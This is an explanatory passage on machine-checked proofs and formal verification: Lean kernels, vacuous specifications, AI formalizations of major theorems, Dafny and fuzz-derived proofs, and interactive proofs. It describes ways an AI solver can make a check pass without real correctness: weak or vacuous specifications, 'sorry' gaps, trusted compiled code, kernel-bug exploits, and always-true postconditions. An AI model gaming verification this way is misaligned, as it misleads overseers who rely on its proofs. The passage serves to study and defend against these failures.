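The part before `:=` states that, for any two claims *p* and *q*, if both hold (assumption *h*), then *q* and *p* hold. The part after `:=` is the proof, which gives the second half of *h* followed by the first. Lean checks that `h.2` proves *q* and `h.1` proves *p*, so the pair proves "*q* and *p*". This matches the statement, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the solver had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would reject it, because the first item in the pair would prove *p* where the statement requires *q*.

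The *kernel* is the small program that does the final check of each proof. The rest of Lean helps people find proofs and fills in routine steps, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. In the terms used for certificates, the statement is the specification, the proof is the certificate, and the kernel is part of the trusted base.

The trusted base also includes the *axioms*, the principles that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept: two statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and related objects are equal when a definition treats them as the same.

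### A statement that looks right

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this version of it:

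```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, because in Lean `ℕ` means the whole numbers including 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof and the solver will fail to find one. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes it.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Dividing Fermat's equation by *cⁿ* gives (*a*/*c*)ⁿ + (*b*/*c*)ⁿ = 1, and in any solution *a* and *b* must be smaller than *c*. A solver might therefore write:

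```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → a < c → b < c → n ≥ 3 →
  (a / c)^n + (b / c)^n ≠ 1
```

In ordinary arithmetic, this is Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers in `ℕ`, so *a*/*c* and *b*/*c* are both 0. The statement then reduces to 0 + 0 ≠ 1, which can be proved in a few lines. This is a *vacuous proof*, one that a machine accepts although its specification captures little or nothing of what anyone wanted.

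A checker can catch this mistake by trying a case with a known answer. For *n* = 2, the numbers 3, 4 and 5 solve Fermat's equation, so (3/5)² + (4/5)² should be 1. Lean returns 0, which shows that the division doesn't mean what the solver intended.

How long it takes to check a statement depends on the definitions it uses, not on the length of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only addition, powers and comparison, all of which are in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs far more definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of it, and according to a post on Xena, the file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours, and mathematical definitions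 probably take longer. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the classification would be false and the proof would have failed. This is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but no evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove, such as a definition that lets one entry on the list cover too many groups.

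### From eleven years to eleven days

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. A journal assigned 12 referees, who after four years were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not verify all of the computer calculations. In 2003 Hales started a project to formalize the proof using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project finished in 2014, and the paper describing it has 22 authors.

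Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, using some six billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces). The final proof relies on about 29,500 intermediate theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. A separate program confirmed that the proof's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the one in Mathlib.

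The formal proof has 13 million lines, about 100,000 for each of the 129 pages in Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof. A Lean proof must include every step, however trivial, and the agents also had to prove much of the earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. Reading the formal proof at 200 lines an hour would take 65,000 hours, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem follows, because the kernel checks it.

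The agents shared a network of statements to prove. Before work on a statement began, other agents usually checked whether it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

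The two projects differ in more than speed. Hales's team had to verify enormous calculations, while the agents had a published proof to follow, Mathlib to build on, and an Imperial College London project's plan for the opening steps. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier work. Still, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, had a five-year grant for the same task.

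Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

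A sound check also makes an unreliable solver useful. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Ruiz and colleagues had an agent search for formal proofs of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It solved 9 of them, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It would be exhausting for people to referee every attempt by an agent that solves 2.5% of the problems, but here the kernel discards the failures.

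### OpenAI's two releases

In early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each with a Lean proof. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", or about $200 per problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* also gives roughly $2,000 for all ten. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) incorrectly puts the cost at under $2,000 for each result.

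The $2,000 covers only finding the arguments, not making the results checkable. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized the arguments afterwards. As Willison points out, the sum also leaves out the cost of any attempts that failed.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, with results on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes that the rest might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

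OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three had a formal proof. This is weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, an error placed at random would more likely than not fall in one of those. The better reason to trust formalized results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

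Lean code attached to a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that Paper 194 came with checked Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

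### Accepting a machine-checked proof

Someone who receives an AI-written proof can check it in five steps:

1. Compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language.
2. Read the definitions that the statement uses, down to those in a library that experts have checked, and try them on cases with known answers.
3. Compile the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything else.
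4. List the axioms the proof uses and make sure it has no gaps.
5. Recheck the proof with current versions of independent kernels.

A tool called comparator automates part of this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, it uses a "challenge" file containing the statement to be proved and a "solution" file containing the solver's proof. Comparator checks that the solution proves the stated theorem using only axioms from a permitted list. This is useful only if someone has checked the challenge file. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reference was Mathlib's statement. If the solver writes both files, a match shows only that they agree. OpenAI's challenge file for paper 194 contains the corollary, so a match there does not verify Lech's conjecture.

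In principle anyone can recheck the largest proofs by compiling them, but in practice this takes a much more powerful computer than a laptop. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he had compiled it, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

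The list of axioms reveals two common shortcuts. A solver can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean adds an axiom to the list. A solver can also have Lean run compiled code and accept the result without a proof, which means the compiler must be trusted too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the second shortcut is risky. For one input, Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an empty string was not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean marked the proof as correct, but the list showed a fourth axiom.

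*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports similar checks of the operators' own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Eight theorems also listed an axiom that the site hadn't mentioned. In at least one case, the axiom appeared because a routine fact was proved differently in a new version of Lean, though the theorem's meaning hadn't changed. Anyone who publishes a formal proof should therefore record which version of Lean checked it.

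### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no gaps, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it, but it proved nothing about the conjecture because it exploited a bug in each kernel. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The week-old version of nanoda that accepted the proof did check that part but had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of receiving a clear report.

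Paulson, who develops another proof assistant, doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. They require Lean to store complete proofs, which uses a lot of memory, and he knows of no case where one caught an error that the first kernel had missed. However, De Moura reports that a researcher at OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, and that the second kernel nanoda caught all of them.

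Paulson and the OpenAI researcher can both be right, because Paulson is talking about errors in proofs that people had submitted, while the researcher was deliberately looking for weaknesses. The deliberate search is the better guide for someone overseeing an AI system that might exploit a bug to pass a check. So far, this danger is mostly theoretical. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

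A second kernel helps less if it shares the first one's design. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had adapted that part from the original. Lean's developers responded by proving a kernel correct. Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory contains none. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck it.

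This still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and the compiler, which could introduce mistakes when it turns con-leche into a program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. A bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) explains that one command now rechecks a proof with both versions and several other kernels, but that the present method won't scale to the largest planned libraries, which would exceed a billion lines.

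### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel checks the one-line theorem about *p* and *q* the same way it checks Fermat's Last Theorem, so mathematicians still have to judge whether a result is new or important. Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat formalization, since Wiles had already proved the theorem. The work showed for the first time that a machine could formalize something so complex so quickly.

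A formal proof also doesn't show who deserves credit. A solver can take its main idea from an obscure paper without citing it, and the kernel will still accept the proof, so someone who knows the field has to compare the argument with earlier work. In June 2026 mathematicians warned in the Leiden Declaration that AI companies are using published research without consent and threatening the integrity of attribution. OpenAI holds that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be a misrepresentation, and it has promised better citations in future releases.

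Human understanding is the hardest thing to supply when a proof leaves it out. A mathematician can use the theorem after reading one line, but trying to learn why it is true from 13 million lines of mostly machine-written code would be hopeless. Anthropic published a written walk-through alongside the proof and doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. For example, if a definition in a shared library is slightly wrong, thousands of theorems may depend on it before anyone reads it closely enough to notice.

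## Formal specifications and proofs for software

A proof assistant can check statements about programs as well as numbers. The four tests of the city's pipe program covered four combinations of year and breaks, while a proof would cover every combination. But someone first has to write down what the program should do. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, whereas most software has no agreed statement of correct behavior.

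### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Take a program that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it could look like this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures r in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= r
{
  r := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
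    invariant r in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= r
  {
    if a[k] > r { r := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which must be true of the input. Here the list must not be empty, since an empty list has no largest number. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must be true of the output. The result *r* must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. Both postconditions are needed, because a program could satisfy the first alone by always returning the first number in the list, and the second alone by returning a number larger than any in the list.

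An *invariant* is a claim that stays true each time the program goes around a loop. Here the main one is that *r* is at least as large as the first *k* numbers. It lets the verifier reason about lists of any length:

1. Before the loop, *k* is 1 and *r* is the first number, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterwards, because the program replaces *r* whenever the next number is larger.
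3. When the loop ends, *k* equals the length of the list, so *r* is at least as large as every number in it.

For the list 5, 3, 7, *r* is 5, then 5 again, then 7. Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and gives it to an automatic solver. The invariants are part of the proof, so a reader who only wants to know what the program guarantees can skip them and read the `requires` and `ensures` lines.

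### A specification that zero satisfies

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the same task to show how a specification can fail. Their example amounts to this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

This program returns 0 for 5, 3, 7. Dafny accepts it because `MaxCorrect`, despite its name, requires only that the result not be negative.

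An assumption that nothing satisfies is just as harmful. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate the deliberately wrong step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Similarly, a program whose precondition required a list of negative length would be "correct" whatever it returned.

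### Twenty years for 8,700 lines

Until recently, proofs about real software took too much work for most people. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler, among the first large successes. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

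Tolmach and Klaus point out that part of that effort was years of expert work on seL4's specification. Better tools for writing proofs do less to reduce that part.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem found a way to verify thousands of lines of code without writing a new specification for each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing because it takes part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

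A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Even among inputs of just 20 bytes, there are more than 10⁴⁸. The project replaced the trials with a theorem about all inputs up to a limit:

1. A compiler turns the test program and library into instructions for RISC-V, a processor design.
2. The expected outcome of the fuzz test becomes a formal statement about those instructions.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean.
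4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof against the statement.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that each of the 239 proved test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program that contains all the code it needs, a fixed amount of memory, and a processor and Linux system that behave like the project's models of them. The work took a few weeks.

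Estimates of the proofs' total length vary widely. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 180 million lines in total and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles (2026) mentions a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

The attempts at proof also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library to finish a proof, the theorem applies only to the patched version, and users of the old version still have the bug. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try to prove them.

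The project avoided most of the difficulty of writing specifications because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library. This specification also limits what the theorems cover. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy such a theorem, unless its fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. Claude was able to prove something stronger for the compression library zlib in the Linux kernel because its data format has a published standard, and the proof shows that the code follows that standard.

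Proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, which Keles considers a real advantage because compilers have many bugs. But a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't apply to the instructions that run on a phone or laptop with another kind of processor. OpenNET adds that the models leave out multithreading, code that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware.

### Proving a specific promise

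Forward secrecy is a much harder property to state. It means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified this and other security properties of the unmodified code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. At 200 lines an hour, reading the proofs would take 32,500 hours, while reading the specifications and definitions would take 130. Even 130 hours of expert reading is more than most software projects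 would pay for.

### What the verifier accepted

Vempaty and colleagues measured what happens when a model writes the specification as well as the program and nobody reviews either. They separate three checks:

- *Acceptance*: does the verifier accept the program?
- *Binding*: does at least one postcondition refer to a separately defined specification?
- *Fidelity*: does the specification capture what the user wanted?

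They first reproduced an existing system in which a model solves a problem in Dafny and a compiler translates the result into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of short programming tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
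| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% figure, set against 99.1%, exaggerates the problem because, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. The first version of `Largest` above would fail their binding check because it states its postconditions directly instead of naming a separate definition, while the version that returns 0 would pass because it names `MaxCorrect`. The middle row is better evidence of the problem. About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had no claim about their results to prove. It still proved some useful facts, such as that the programs eventually stop.

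The model may have been copying the example in its instructions rather than cheating. That example also lacked a postcondition and relied on test cases, which Dafny assumes to pass during verification and checks only when the program runs.

For the third check, Vempaty and colleagues ran their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding check, on two sets of Rust problems. Among programs in which every component had a proof, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on the first set, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did on the second. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test software or the tests themselves could also cause failures.

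A program can pass its tests even when its specification is poor. On the second set, 1,316 attempts had both a proof and a perfect test result. Only 535 (41%) also passed a stricter evaluation, which, among other checks, runs the postcondition as a program to see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. In many of the others, the code was probably fine but the proof guaranteed less than it seemed to.

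In the reproduced system, programs with postconditions passed hidden tests less often than programs without them (80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval, 59.6% versus 66.1% on LeetCodeDataset, and 53.2% versus 62.6% on LiveCodeBench). The model chose when to write specifications and may have done so on harder problems, so these results don't show that writing specifications makes code worse. Vempaty and colleagues also compared VCG with the same model writing Rust directly, without specifications or proofs. The pass rates differed by only 3–5 percentage points, and so many parts of the process differed that the comparison can't isolate the effect of verification.

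### How often models produce a proof

If a person supplies the specification, a model still has to write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in three languages. A model usually had five attempts per task and, on each retry, saw the error messages from the previous attempt.

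| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Combined scores like those in the last column often overstate how well AI systems perform in practice, because a user can't tell which model got the answer right. Here the verifier identifies the correct answer, so a user willing to pay for nine models would get the higher rate.

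The specifications were less reliable than the proofs. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. In those cases, the model had solved the wrong problem. The team also had to block shortcuts such as using a command to make the verifier assume a contradiction, or rewriting a postcondition so that it is always true.

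Models were improving quickly. On an older benchmark where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, Bursuc and colleagues report that scores rose in about a year from 68% for a single model to 96% for several combined. The best single model reached 89%.

Lean remained hard for longer. On 161 Lean tasks from another benchmark, CLEVER, the nine models together solved 8.1% in 2025. A chart in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests*, with data to April 2026, still shows a gap of 75–95% between passing tests and producing proofs. By autumn 2026, teams of agents with far more than five attempts were proving properties of Signal, so low scores on these benchmarks are a poor guide to what a well-funded project can now do.

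### Bugs outside the proof

Even a correct proof of a good specification relies on a trusted base, the parts of the system that the proof assumes work. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it assumed that the runtime worked. Fuzzing therefore remains useful after a proof, particularly for the parts in the trusted base.

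The trusted base grows when the proof is about a model of the program, a formal description of its behavior, rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude was asked to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially returned the textbook description of the method Etcd uses. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

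Testing the model before proving anything about it catches some of these mismatches. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a separate agent had to approve it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

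Agreement on test inputs doesn't prove that two programs always behave the same. Alongside the library proofs, Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter matched real Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

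### Will verification become routine?

The dispute over whether proofs can make software trustworthy is nearly fifty years old. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in other work, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They also argued that requirements start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification can't itself be formal.

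Proof checkers have largely overcome the first argument, since nobody has to read the proofs. The second argument still holds, and it matters more now that proofs take less work to produce. Keles argues that people could once assume a "formally verified" system had a meaningful specification, because verification took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on it, and others reviewed and built on the result. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of such software a thousandfold, far more than researchers can examine.

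Keles also notes that a person can check a bug report by reproducing the failure, but a proof covers every case, and a mistake in any definition can undermine it. Tolmach and Klaus reach a similar conclusion from experience with AI-written specifications. They cite an agent whose Lean translations of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Verus.

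Optimists expect falling costs to outweigh these problems. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for verification to AI agents, which write programs people no longer understand and also make proofs cheaper. In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, the verification company Galois suggests that security may no longer depend on racing to fix each new flaw. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* goes further and predicts that proof checking will make human code review unnecessary.

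That last prediction holds only if someone reviews the specification, and the benefit depends on the specification being simpler than the program. The two postconditions of `Largest` are easier to understand than its loop. For the city's pipe program, whose central line is `year < 1940 and breaks >= 3`, the specification would repeat that line. A solver that misread "before 1940" would make the same mistake in both places, and the proof would still succeed. Keles adds that some software, such as a user interface, has no formula that defines correctness.

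The evidence so far supports the optimists on properties that many programs share, such as never crashing, and on software with a published standard. The skeptics are right that specifications are now the bottleneck for behavior that one customer wants from one program.

### Reviewing a specification

A reviewer can catch most of the faults described above without reading any proof. The steps below use `Largest` as the example.

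1. Write the requirements in ordinary language before looking at the formal version, then match each one to a precondition or postcondition. Anything without a match, such as speed, needs another check.
2. Find an input that meets all the preconditions, and make sure they don't exclude inputs that users will supply. The list 5, 3, 7 should qualify, and so should a list of negative numbers.
3. Try the postconditions on right and wrong outputs. For 5, 3, 7 they should accept 7 and reject 0, 5 and 8. `MaxCorrect` accepts all four.
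4. Plant small bugs in the program and run the verifier again. If it still accepts a version that returns the smallest number, the specification is too weak.
5. If the proof is about a model of the program, run both on the same inputs and compare the results.
6. List everything the proof assumes, including axioms, skipped checks, the compiler or processor model and the runtime. Fuzz the parts that can run.
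7. Fix the approved specification so that the solver can't edit it, and have the verifier check the final program against that copy.
8. Publish the property together with its limits. "This test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, if our models of RISC-V and Linux are right" tells users much more than "this library is formally verified".

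## Checking a computation by questioning the system that ran it

A formal proof about a program covers every run, but it can take millions of lines. Often a checker only needs to know whether one run gave the right result. The checker can find out by asking the solver a few random questions, which takes far less work than repeating the run, as long as the solver can't predict the questions.

### Freivalds's test

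Suppose a solver multiplies two grids of numbers (matrices), *A* and *B*, and reports the product *C*:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

The last number should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to catch such errors without redoing the multiplication. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two always agree. Here *r* has four possible values:

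| *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | *C* times *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Error missed |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Error missed |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Error caught |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Error caught |

A trial misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose some number in *C* is wrong, and every entry of *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies that number's column. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that number's row by the size of the error, so at most one of the two choices can make the mismatch zero.

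Twenty independent trials therefore have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a wrong product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, each trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3 million multiplications of single numbers. Twenty trials take about 60 million, while the schoolbook method of computing the product takes a billion. Unlike a certifying algorithm, the solver only has to supply its answer.

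The checker has to choose *r* after the solver has committed to *C*. If the solver knew in advance that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of *C* and still pass.

### Questions that the solver has to answer

In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends random questions to the solver and judges the replies. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, describe one for showing that two networks are really different, and not the same network with its points relabelled. If they were the same, the solver could show which points correspond. For networks that differ, nobody knows a short certificate that always works, but the checker can do this:

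1. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles the labels.
2. It sends the shuffled network to the solver and asks which one it came from.
3. It repeats this 24 times and accepts only if every reply is right.

Suppose one network is a square and the other is a triangle with an extra point attached to one corner. Both have four points and four links, but only the triangle has a point with three links, so the solver can always tell them apart. If both were squares, the solver could only guess which one a shuffled copy came from, and it would get all 24 right about once in 17 million attempts.

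The checker needs to know the two networks and its own secret choices, but not how to tell large networks apart, which can be very hard.

### Catching a false sum

Questions can also test long calculations. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, and add up its values for the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The total is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, but suppose the solver claims 12.

1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* as a formula in *x*. The right formula is 5*x* + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support its claim of 12, the solver has to send a different one, say 6*x* + 3.
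2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 10. The solver's formula gives 63, so the solver must now defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 63. The true value is 53.
3. The checker asks for *g*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The right one is 13*y* + 20. To reach 63, the solver sends, say, 23*y* + 20.
4. The checker picks a random *y*, say 7, and computes *g*(10, 7) itself. It gets 111, while the solver's formula gives 181, so it rejects the claim.

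Whenever a claim is false, the solver has to send a false formula to support it. The false formula and the correct one both describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the solver goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick that point. If the checker chooses from a million numbers in each round, the solver's chance of going undetected over both rounds is at most two in a million.

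With two variables, this is more work than adding four numbers. With 40 variables, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 rounds and a single evaluation of *g*.

### What the classical theorems cover

Around 1990, computer scientists found that they could turn a wide range of problems into sums of this kind. The resulting theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The computation may take an impractically long time. For many board games, for example, a solver could convince a fast checker that the first player can force a win, even if the winning strategy is far too long to write down.

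The theorem allows the solver unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes later work that removes the need for unlimited power in many practical computations. In *doubly efficient* proofs, an honest solver does a feasible amount of work and the checker does much less. Other methods, already used in blockchains, make checking even faster with cryptography, but they are sound only against solvers that can't break the cryptography.

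### Models that answer the checker's questions

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking program. People write the program and prove that it rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, whichever model produced them. The guarantee for the trained model is weaker, since the program only has to accept its proofs on most inputs of the kind it trained on.

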